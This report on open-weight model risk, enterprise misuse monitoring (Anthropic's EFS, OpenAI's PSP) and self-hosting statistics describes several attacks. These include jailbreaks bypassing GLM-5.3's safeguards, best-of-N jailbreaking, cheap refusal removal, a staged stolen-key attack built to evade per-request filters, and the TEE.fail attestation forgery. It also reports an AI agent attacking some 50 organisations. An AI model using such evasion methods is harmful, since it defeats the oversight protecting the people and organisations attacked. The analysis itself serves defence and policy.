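One argument for keeping such weights private is that after release nobody can recall them or watch how people use the copies, so a developer that misjudges a model can't correct the mistake. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore focuses mostly on what developers do before release.

GLM-5.3 is the best test of this argument so far. Z.ai trained it specifically to find security flaws, and in August 2026 the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During the delay, only selected security partners could use the model.

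The delay did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and would benefit from restrictions on open weights. But safeguards on earlier open-weight models also hardly interfered with the government tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and another government evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), calls that model's performance on safeguards and security mixed.

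An experiment at Epoch AI shows what an unsophisticated attacker could do with GLM-5.3. Firefox's programmers publish the code that fixes a flaw before most users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model up to 48 hours to do this for each of six Firefox releases. It succeeded every time, for about $1,000 in computing per release, and produced a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on building a realistic test environment and on early trials, which an attacker might or might not need to repeat.

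The researchers used hosted copies of GLM-5.3, and no provider, including Z.ai, stopped them. They had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers. A host could have run filters, compared sessions and closed the account, so oversight was possible but missing. Rules that cover only downloads would not address this gap in hosted services.

Supporters of open weights reply that open-weight models add little to what criminals can already do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisits his earlier argument that a leak of Claude Mythos Preview's weights would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Anthropic had shown this hacking-capable model only to selected partners in April 2026. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release Lambert saw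 little public evidence of new harm.

A rush of critical flaws in widely used software and reports of large hacks followed, in what people called "Black October". Lambert still mostly stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He is right to be unsure. Many of the flaws came to light because defenders were looking for them, and he cites no evidence that a downloaded model was behind the hacks. He also points out that an attacker who can break into Firefox still has to get people to visit the malicious page. GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, even though Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 trying.

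Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks counting obstacles this way misses the danger. He argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals are rarely held up by any one task, and that private agents could help with all their tasks. The ShinyHunters cases support his point about how broadly agents can help, since agents did nearly all the work in one of those thefts. But those criminals were using a hosted Anthropic model, which was not the company's strongest. AISI's tests put GLM-5.2 roughly level with Claude Opus models from a few months earlier, so a criminal whom Anthropic bans can now switch to a downloaded model of similar ability.

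Comparing each new open-weight model with the ones already available makes it look harmless. If five models can do something dangerous, publishing a sixth changes little. But each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved. The comparison matters most for a model that is clearly better at something dangerous than anything people can already download. In 2024 a US government agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring them as they improved. The models it could examine were all far less capable than GLM-5.3, so its conclusion is of little use in deciding whether to restrict open weights now.

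#### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

The second reply is that open-weight models arrive later than the best closed models, so defenders with access to the closed ones can fix flaws first. Good evidence supports this. Fasano and colleagues report that the partners Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

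That time may be getting shorter. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in the summer of 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's later estimate for GLM-5.3 is based on different tests, so it doesn't show whether the gap has widened again.

Even a long lag helps only if people install the fixes. In the Firefox experiment, the model used the published fixes to find the flaws, and its fastest attack took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which is quick for a browser but too slow to keep ahead of such an attack. A hospital that updates its medical software twice a year benefits much less from a five-month lag.

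#### Research, defence and concentrated power

Independent researchers, such as AISI's Model Transparency team, need weights for some kinds of safety work. Nearly all the experiments on backdoors, serving software and activations in earlier sections would have been impossible with a closed model. This is a strong reason to publish the weights of most models, but a weaker reason to publish those of the most dangerous ones, because developers could give approved laboratories private access instead.

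The Hugging Face incident is better evidence for general release. The company's staff needed a capable model that night and had no time to apply for an exemption, and the best hosted models refused their requests. A company with only a weak local model might have had nothing adequate to use. But providers could also fix this by approving incident responders in advance.

The last argument is that open weights make it much harder for a few companies, or a government through an order like the one in June, to decide who may use the best models. The companies' positions deserve some suspicion, though, because each matches what the company sells. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and prefer to keep the most capable models closed, while NVIDIA, which sells the chips people need to run open models, favours openness.

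A column in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should strengthen their defences instead. The battle probably is unwinnable in the long run, but a delay of a few months is still useful if defenders use it. Mozilla notes that the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. The evidence so far supports delaying the release of a model that is clearly more capable than any people can already download, but gives little support to restricting other models.

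### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so anyone who removes the refusals can get it back. If the developer filters out the relevant texts before training, an attacker has less to recover. *International AI Safety Report 2025* treats this as a sturdier protection for open-weight models than changes to the finished model.

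The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering out biology texts that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about those topics and about as well on everything else. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with earlier protections had withstood.

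The filtered models could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine could look up some of what it had never learned. These models were also small, and larger models might infer missing facts from related facts.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data works better for biology than for hacking. A model can summarise letters well without certain facts about viruses, but much of the skill needed to find a security flaw is ordinary code reading. Filtering that out would ruin the model for programmers. Z.ai did the opposite with GLM-5.3 and trained it on security tasks.

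### Testing before release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should test the model with the kinds of changes an attacker might later make, since good behaviour in the original version is little evidence of how a changed version will behave. Before releasing gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, for example, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

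*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that gpt-oss-120B scored within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory work. Other open-weight models, such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add to the biological capability already available, but went ahead because it expected the addition to be small.

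Such a test protects people only if a bad result would stop the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in stages and withholding any that can't be released safely. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting the safety margin differently for open weights, because the developer can't add protections after release. In practice, that means withholding an open-weight model at a lower level of risk than a hosted one. Z.ai's two-week delay looks short by this standard, and it dealt mainly with safeguards that users could remove.

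### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, including foreign developers whose models people in the EU can download. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Developer of an ordinary closed model | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
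| Developer of an ordinary model under a free and open-source licence | The copyright policy and the training-data summary |
| Developer of a model with *systemic risk*, open or closed | All of the above, plus safety tests, measures to reduce serious risks, incident reports and protection against theft |
| Someone who modifies a model substantially | The developer's duties, but only for the modification |
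| An organisation that runs an unmodified model for its own staff | None of these |

The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot trained the smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, so Kimi K3 is probably over the threshold. If so, an open licence would not excuse Moonshot from any of the duties.

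Some of these duties are poorly suited to open-weight models. A developer has to track and report serious incidents, but it can't see what people do with their copies of the model, so it depends on victims, researchers and the press to learn of them.

The rule for people who modify models leaves a larger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing Llama 2 70B's refusals cost less than $200, whereas training the model cost millions. Whoever removed them would be thousands of times below the threshold, although removing refusals affects safety far more than most expensive changes do. Criminal law may still apply to what people do with the altered model.

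### The operator's own logs

An organisation that runs a model for its staff can restore several of the lost safeguards. It can give every employee a separate login, record who asked what, have someone check unusual activity, and add a filter. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A hospital could run this filter on the same server as its main model and keep the text in the building.

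The hospital also needs rules for the people who read the logs. The logs will contain patients' details, and a nurse who asks the model about her own depression has good reason not to want her manager to see the conversation. A sensible arrangement is to have the filter flag a few conversations, require a second person's approval before anyone opens them, and delete the rest after a fixed period.

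A hospital can use its own logs to catch an employee misusing its model or an agent ignoring its instructions. Logs don't help against a fraudster who runs a model on their own machine, because the fraudster sets the rules and can turn logging off.

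## Monitoring for misuse while the customer keeps the logs

A hospital that runs its own model can search its logs for misuse, but the model's developer doesn't see them. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a compromise for their hosted models. The provider runs the model and uses software to check for misuse, while the customer stores the prompts and answers in its own cloud account. Both designs arose from a dispute over Anthropic's storage of business customers' text.

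### The 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, it required 30-day storage of every prompt and answer for anyone using them. The rule overrode zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, including those of customers who reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. An organisation with ZDR that sent a request to Fable 5 got an error until an administrator turned retention on. The administrator could do this for just one workspace, a separate area of the account. Nothing changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

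According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log that reviewers can't alter records the access. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, the text stays with the cloud company.

Many banks, hospitals and law firms still could not use the models, and contracts were probably a bigger obstacle than privacy rules. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outside company would store their documents. A business that adds another company to its list of data holders also has to notify its own customers and update their contracts, as Anthropic learned when it asked such businesses. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes the problem to privacy frameworks and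 the GDPR, but the GDPR has no general ban on keeping text for 30 days for a stated purpose.

On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which would look for misuse over time while preserving zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the plan with Anthropic's requirement to keep data logs. On 1 September, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), together with Claude Fable 5.1.

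CX Today's headline overstates how much Anthropic relaxed its retention rule. On 4 December, Anthropic still applied its June rule of 30-day retention to every Fable and Mythos model, including Fable 5.2, unless the customer had EFS or special permission. Customers with EFS can hold the stored text themselves.

### How far the two systems had got by December

EFS wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models under plain ZDR in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this exception applies only to a customer's own internal applications, and Anthropic may withdraw it. The exception somewhat weakens the case for the original rule, because for months Anthropic was willing to serve its strongest generally available models without storing any text, as long as it could choose the customers.

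*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the public beta of EFS opened on 23 November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists it as available on Anthropic's own platform and that platform's version on Amazon's cloud, as well as on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft's Foundry was still to come. Claude Enterprise, the version for office staff, was in Anthropic's September plan but isn't on Pogorelec's list.

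OpenAI had promised to start its rollout and publish a technical paper in September. By 23 November, it listed ZDR with PSP among the settings for approved programmers' accounts, provided a set-up guide, and referred readers to the technical white paper. Both systems therefore existed by December, but the EFS beta was less than two weeks old, too new to have a track record.

### An attack that no single request reveals

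Suppose a thief steals the API key that a hospital's IT contractor uses to reach a hosted model. Over ten days, he sends these requests among hundreds of the contractor's own.

| Request | Innocent reason | The thief's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| List the computers on this network and the software they run | An inventory | To find the patient records |
| Explain this error from the records server's login page | A repair | To get in |
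| Sort these 4,000 user names by department | A staff directory | To pick accounts worth taking over |
| Write a script that compresses folders and uploads them at night | A backup | To copy the records out |
| Draft a firm letter about a payment due in 72 hours | An unpaid invoice | To demand a ransom |

A filter that scores one request at a time would have to let all five through, because IT staff make such requests every day. If it blocked them, the contractor would soon stop using the model. Software that can read all five together might detect that the folders in the fourth request came from the server in the second, and that the letter is addressed to the server's owner.

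Pogorelec describes a real case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent attacked roughly 50 organisations, handed parts of the work to other agents, and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. Each helper agent might see only a small, unremarkable task.

*Best-of-N jailbreaking* is a simpler example. The attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, with changed spelling or word order, in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each version has a 1 per cent chance, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

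1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

A filter with no memory blocks about 297 of them and never notices that they came from one person.

The provider doesn't need the text to catch this second attack. Even under ordinary ZDR, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and nearly 300 alarms from one account in an afternoon are suspicious regardless of what the prompts said. The hospital thief sets off no alarms, so counting them wouldn't catch him. A one-line summary of each request wouldn't help much either, because the server's name becomes important only when it appears again. Anthropic's argument for storing text is therefore convincing for attacks made of harmless-looking steps, but weaker for repeated attempts to do the same forbidden thing.

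A thirty-day window is a compromise. It would have covered all of the three-week attack with a stolen access key that Anthropic described in its misuse report, but a thief who spread five requests over three months would escape detection.

### Anthropic's design, step by step

Suppose the contractor uses Claude through Anthropic's own platform and has switched on every part of EFS.

Anthropic's servers decrypt each prompt and run the model, and the usual filters check that one request. Anthropic's system then sends the prompt and answer to storage the contractor rents from Amazon or Google, encrypted with a key the contractor controls. Anthropic keeps no copy after the transfer, according to Pogorelec.

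An automated program reads a rolling window of this stored traffic. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, it looks for misuse such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody is using stolen or leaked credentials. If the program finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a *Safety Case*, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The contractor's security team can collect the alert from the storage or have it sent to the system that gathers the company's other security alarms.

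Someone on the team then reads those transcripts. They may find that a colleague was running an authorised test of the hospital's defences, which would produce much the same requests as a real attack. Or they may find the thief and cancel the key. According to Abdullahi, the team reports back to Anthropic in either case. Anthropic's staff can't read the transcripts, so they depend on the contractor for any human judgement of them.

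Large customers wanted this arrangement. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 companies and with a security group whose members include the largest US banks. Many of these firms restrict who may see legal advice, drug-safety reports or market-moving information, and their own reviewers already have clearance. Wells Fargo's security chief, named as Munish Kumar Sharma in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

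Customers can use their own storage, their own encryption keys and a review process that excludes Anthropic's staff, but they have to choose each option separately. If a company chooses only its own storage, an Anthropic employee could still read its flagged chats. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays within its systems.

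EFS is free, but the cloud company charges for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. Under EFS, customers can't run Anthropic's hosted agents or submit new work to its batch service, which processes large jobs in the background. A hospital, for example, couldn't use the batch service to summarise ten years of old records overnight. The agreement also doesn't cover file uploads, which ordinary ZDR excludes too.

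Anthropic's right to keep flagged text for up to two years applies "regardless of arrangement", which seems to conflict with the promise that Anthropic holds no copy once the text is in the customer's storage. A hospital should have a lawyer review this clause and ask Anthropic to state in the contract which of the two applies to EFS.

### How OpenAI's design differs

With PSP, the text is also kept in storage that the customer controls. The August preview included a second version, in which OpenAI stores the text but the customer holds the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy. In both versions, an automated system compares related requests, and the customer receives the full alert.

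OpenAI also gets its own signal with the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records and, if it appeals, choose to show OpenAI some of the text. The exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies.

If the system mistakes the contractor's authorised test for an attack, the contractor's own team reviews the case and explains it under Anthropic's design. Under OpenAI's, OpenAI might restrict the account because of the label, and the contractor would have to choose between showing OpenAI sensitive details of the hospital's network and losing the service while it disputed the restriction.

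OpenAI's design works better if the customer is the criminal, because with PSP, OpenAI learns the category of the offence without relying on the customer to report it. A gang that set up a software company and obtained EFS would receive the alerts about its own attack and could report that nothing was wrong. Anthropic would then have only its filters on single requests and its initial choice of which customers to accept.

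Neither design clearly stops an attack spread over several victims' accounts. In its announcement, Anthropic promises to compare traffic across accounts but doesn't say whether those accounts can belong to different customers. If they can't, a thief with keys from five companies could send one of his five requests through each, and the requests would not be compared with one another.

If OpenAI withdraws ZDR from a customer for a particular model, it can also store that customer's text in encrypted logs on its own systems. It calls this *Private Retention*, formerly "Eyes Off". No employee may read those logs unless the law requires it. A customer that chose OpenAI because it would not store their text should check what the contract says about future models.

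### The provider's software still reads the text

Anthropic advertised EFS as giving customers "complete privacy", equal to ZDR. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, objects that EFS is closer to "zero data custody", because Anthropic keeps a standing permission to read the data. The Stack makes the point more mildly, noting that the new policy still requires Anthropic to monitor use.

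MindStudio is right about the label. The old ZDR left no text in storage once the customer had its answer, but EFS keeps the text in the customer's storage, and the provider's software reads it again later. This gives hackers one more place to steal the text from. A court could also order the customer to produce it, when under the old ZDR there might have been nothing to produce.

The provider's computers already have to process every prompt to answer it. Having software also check prompts for misuse adds little risk if it outputs only warnings about cyberattacks. That should satisfy most companies that worry about the provider's employees learning their secrets, as long as the software does only what the provider promises.

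However, the provider writes the software and can change what it looks for. The current list covers weapons and stolen passwords. A government could order the provider to add a category, or the provider could add one to protect its business. This is plausible, since Fable 5 launched with unannounced limits on AI research. There is no sign that either company uses its new monitoring in this way, but a customer who only receives alerts would struggle to find out if one did.

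Even if the customer holds the encryption key, software has to decrypt the text before it can search it for an attack. Usually, the provider's program sends the customer's key service a request to unlock each piece, and the service records the request. The customer can see how often the program reads the data and can cut off its access, though the customer would then presumably lose the model as well. But while the program works, the readable text is in the memory of a machine that the provider or a cloud company runs, and an administrator with full control of that machine could in principle copy it.

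In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details of OpenAI's system weren't public, so outsiders couldn't check its main claim. A white paper helps experts judge whether the design is sound, but it can't prove that the servers are running that design at any given time.

### Confidential computing

Some processors can provide that kind of proof. In *confidential computing*, a program runs in a part of the machine that the operator can't look into, and the hardware certifies which program is running.

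The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a protected program starts, the chip encrypts the program's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled data. The chip also calculates a hash of the software. Before sending a prompt, the customer's device requests proof of which software is running, a step called *remote attestation*. The chip signs the hash, together with a fresh encryption key that exists only inside the protected area. The device checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects. If both are correct, it encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it.

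Apple uses a version of this for Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple built the servers around its own chips and left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a running machine. The server deletes each request after answering it. Apple publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect and lists the hash of each version in a public log that it can't rewrite without being detected. The phone sends requests only to servers that can prove they run a listed version. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Apple.

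Tinfoil, a start-up, does something similar for open-weight models. It runs them on servers with NVIDIA graphics cards that have a confidential mode, and it publishes its server code. Its app checks the server's hash against that code before sending the prompt. If the hash also covers the weights, the customer can tell which model is answering, so a host could no longer sell Gemma under the name of Llama. The solicitor could use a model much too large for her laptop without trusting Tinfoil's retention policy.

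The protection has known weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. Because the chip always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, they could work out secret keys from patterns in the traffic. They could then forge an attestation to make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, and they showed that this also undermined the protection of NVIDIA's cards. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop attacks by someone with physical access to the server.

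The people running the data centre have physical access to the machines. Confidential computing protects well against a curious administrator or a remote hacker, but much less well against a company, or a government with a warrant, that is prepared to open the machine.

A valid attestation also proves only which program is running. Someone competent has to read the code and judge that it doesn't leak, and do this again after each update. Most customers will rely on strangers for this. The protected program may also have ordinary bugs, such as the one in llama.cpp that lets one user restore another's conversation. An eavesdropper can still see the size and timing of encrypted messages, which researchers have used to guess the topic of a chat. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which for Private Cloud Compute is Apple, the company that runs the service.

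#### Monitoring inside the protected area

Private Cloud Compute and Tinfoil show how to hide text from the operator, but if the server keeps no record of requests, nobody can compare the thief's five requests. A provider could put the monitoring program inside the protected area, where it would read the stored text and release only alerts. Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, argues in his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* for combining encryption, confidential computing and attestation in roughly this way. He expects stronger guarantees than a written policy can give, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

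Customers can verify what the monitor does only if someone outside the company can read its code, but if the code is published, attackers can practise against it until their requests pass. A reasonable compromise is to publish the hash and show the code to a few independent auditors, who would confirm that it looks only for weapons and stolen passwords. Customers would then have to trust the auditors, which for most of them is better than trusting the provider.

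### Compared with running the model yourself

| Arrangement | Who keeps the logs | Who controls the version | Who can end access | Who looks for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on own server | The organisation | The organisation | Nobody outside can switch it off | The organisation, among its own users |
| Closed model under ordinary ZDR | Nobody keeps the text | The provider | The provider, or a government through it | The provider's filters, mostly one request at a time |
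| Closed model under EFS, all options on | The customer | Anthropic | Anthropic, its cloud partner or a government | Software run by Anthropic or the cloud company, across requests; then the customer's staff |
| Closed model under PSP, customer's storage | The customer | OpenAI | OpenAI or a government | OpenAI's software, across requests; then the customer's staff, with a label for OpenAI |
| Open-weight model in confidential hosting | Nobody, or the customer | The host, though the customer may be able to check it | The host, though the customer can take the model elsewhere | Only what the host builds into the protected program |

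EFS and PSP give customers custody of the logs, one of the three things people want from self-hosting, and add misuse detection that a small security team couldn't build. They don't help with the other two, independence from the provider and auditability. If EFS had existed in June, its customers would have lost Fable 5 on the same night as everyone else. A hospital that has to rerun a disputed summary next year would still need the provider to keep the old model available.

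The choice depends on why an organisation considered running its own model. A bank whose only obstacle was the 30-day rule can now use one of the strongest models without buying a server, but a ministry that fears a foreign government's orders gains almost nothing from this change.

### Who can use them

Both companies decide which customers qualify. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* is a request form with a warning that filling it in doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI's approved ZDR customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical conditions before adding PSP. Consumers can't get either system. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* lists ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans among the excluded plans, and Anthropic's individual plans keep their ordinary retention terms.

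Small organisations may find the practical demands harder than the application. They need a business cloud account, someone who can manage encryption keys, and someone who will read a Safety Case outside working hours and know how to respond. Anthropic discussed the design with a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies, all of which have such staff, but a rural hospital may have only one IT manager.

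The solicitor might eventually get some of the benefit through her legal software. Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer ZDR on the Fable models to their own eligible business customers, and it is working to extend EFS to such products. If the software's maker joined, Anthropic would no longer store her client's letter, but the maker might.

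## How many people and organisations run their own models

Nobody has a reliable count of the people and organisations that run their own language models. Providers can count the requests their customers send, but no company sees how often a solicitor uses a model on her own laptop. Most published figures measure the use of open-weight models, which is easier to count, but much of that use happens on other companies' servers. A solicitor who pays a host to run Kimi K3 counts as a user of an open-weight model, even though the host receives any client letter she enters.

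### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

The most precise figures come from *gateways*, services that let a company use many models through one connection. A gateway's operator handles every request, so it can calculate each model's share of the tokens.

Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, published an index of traffic through its gateway in November 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in early November, in a sample of more than 10,000 organisations. According to the notes to the index, this share covers only tokens sent to models that Databricks itself hosts. It therefore includes no self-hosting, and an organisation that moved all its work to its own server would no longer be counted.

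The growth had also stopped by November. The open-weight share reached about 33 per cent in September and then settled at around 31 per cent, while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. Le Monde Informatique rightly warns that the timing doesn't prove the price cuts stopped the growth.

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, reports a more dramatic change. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows open-weight models' share of its gateway's tokens rising from 11 per cent in April to 29 per cent in June. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) puts the August share at 56 per cent. Yet only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production, in a system that people actually use, in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

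A few heavy users can produce such a gap. If 12 customers out of 100 each send three million tokens a day to open-weight models, and the other 88 each send one million to closed ones, open-weight models have 29 per cent of the tokens with 12 per cent of the customers. The real open-weight traffic was also concentrated in one developer's models, with DeepSeek's taking 22.6 per cent of all tokens in June, more than three-quarters of the open-weight total.

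Agents make token counts an even worse guide to the number of users, because one programmer whose agent runs overnight can use more tokens than a whole office of people asking for summaries. On the broker OpenRouter, agents produce 80 per cent of all tokens, about seven times as many as people do, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an annual report on business spending on AI.

Open-weight models made up eight of the ten most used models by tokens on OpenRouter in August, and seven of those eight came from Chinese developers, Mozilla reports. DeepSeek also overtook Google in weekly requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks. But OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around between hosts, and its rankings exclude usage elsewhere, such as a bank buying Claude directly from Anthropic or a hospital running a model on its own server.

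Menlo's estimate for businesses in general is lower. It puts what it calls open-source models at 19 per cent of usage, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, and only 4 per cent of spending. Menlo is a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic, so it gains when businesses keep paying for closed models. This is a reason for some caution about the 4 per cent figure, but the rise in usage is easier to believe because it runs against Menlo's interest.

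The two figures can both be right because open-weight models are cheap. In Vercel's June data, they handled 29 per cent of tokens but accounted for less than 4 per cent of spending, so the average open-weight token cost about a tenth as much as a closed one, or less. Spending is an especially poor measure of self-hosting, because an organisation with its own server pays for graphics cards, electricity and staff, and may record no spending on models.

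Surveys of developers give the highest numbers. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a survey the research company ran with Mozilla in May 2026. Of 1,494 developers adding AI features to applications, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones. Half used both, 29 per cent used only open models and 21 per cent used only closed ones. In Greater China and the rest of East Asia, 89 per cent used open models.

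These percentages leave out most developers. According to SlashData's *Progression of how developers engage with AI*, only 32 per cent of professional developers added AI features to applications in early 2026. Of that group, 67 per cent used open models, or about a fifth of all professional developers. The survey question also counts developers who call DeepSeek through a hosting provider together with those who run it on their own machines.

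| Published by | Date | Sample | What it counts | Open-weight result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | July to November 2026 | More than 10,000 organisations using its gateway | Tokens sent to models it hosts | 7.3%, rising to 30.9% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | Customers of its gateway | Tokens, and spending | 29% of tokens, under 4% of spending |
| OpenRouter, reported by Mozilla | August 2026 | Customers of the broker | Rank by tokens | Eight of the top ten models |
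| Menlo Ventures | November 2026 | Businesses | Usage, and spending | 19% of usage, 4% of spending |
| SlashData and Mozilla | May 2026 | 1,494 developers adding AI to applications | Developers who use open models for this | 79% |

### More direct signs of self-hosting

Ollama has the largest published user count. Tunguz (2026), in *8.9 Million AI Users*, reports that 8.9 million developers use it and that it gets a million new installs every week. He wrote the post to announce that his investment firm was leading a $65 million funding round for the company, so he had an incentive to choose flattering figures.

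The two figures are also hard to reconcile. At a million a week, new installs would outnumber all 8.9 million users in nine weeks, so most installs can't be adding a lasting user. Some probably come from second computers or automated test machines that reinstall the program for every run, and others from people who try one model and never return. The 8.9 million may also include developers who use only Ollama's cloud models.

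Tunguz adds that 85 per cent of the Fortune 500, or 425 of the largest American companies, uses Ollama. A company can count as a user if just one of its engineers has tried the software. It is quite believable that engineers at that many companies have done so, but this is weak evidence of what the companies themselves have decided to do.

VentureBeat's September survey came closer to asking whether organisations run their own models. Of 62 organisations that planned to adopt a new computing platform for AI within a year and named one, 8 per cent were considering graphics processors on their own premises or in rented space at a data centre, and 5 per cent were considering a set of open-source software that they would manage themselves. Organisations could choose several options, so the two groups may overlap.

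These percentages represent about five and three organisations. Even if the 62 were a random sample, the true share considering their own hardware could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 18 per cent. The question was also about new platforms, so it would miss a hospital that bought a server last year and is not considering another. Some of the 18 per cent considering specialised AI clouds might also plan to run their own models on rented servers. These clouds rent out graphics processors, but often sell hosted models as well.

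On-premise equipment made up 15.9 per cent of global spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, according to the market research company IDC, cited in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The paper takes this as a sign of strong interest in running language models on site. It is weak evidence for that, because the money also paid for machines that train models, recognise faces in video or predict sales. A few giant cloud companies also account for so much of the total that the on-premise share could fall even while thousands of new organisations bought servers.

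Programmers are the people most likely to run their own models, but even they mostly use hosted tools. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which more than 30,000 people answered, the leading coding agents were Claude Code, at 66 per cent, and GitHub Copilot, at 59 per cent. Both normally send code to hosted models, but Claude Code can work with other models, so someone using it may not be using a hosted one. Databricks tested every model in its coding comparison, including DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, inside either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

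Download counts are easy to find, but it is hard to estimate from them how many people use a model. One company's servers may download the same model from Hugging Face each time they start, which adds hundreds of downloads for one user. Another company may download a file once, copy it to an office server and let 500 people use it.

Security scans can both overcount and undercount the organisations that run their own models. Software that searches a company's cloud account for model files will find models that employees tried and then forgot, and may count a small language model inside a spam filter. It also misses models on office computers. Scans of the internet have found perhaps a few tens of thousands of open Ollama servers, but this is only a minimum because properly protected servers don't show up.

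| Measure | What inflates it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama's 8.9 million developers | Cloud-only users, people who have stopped, possible double counting | Users of LM Studio, llama.cpp and vLLM |
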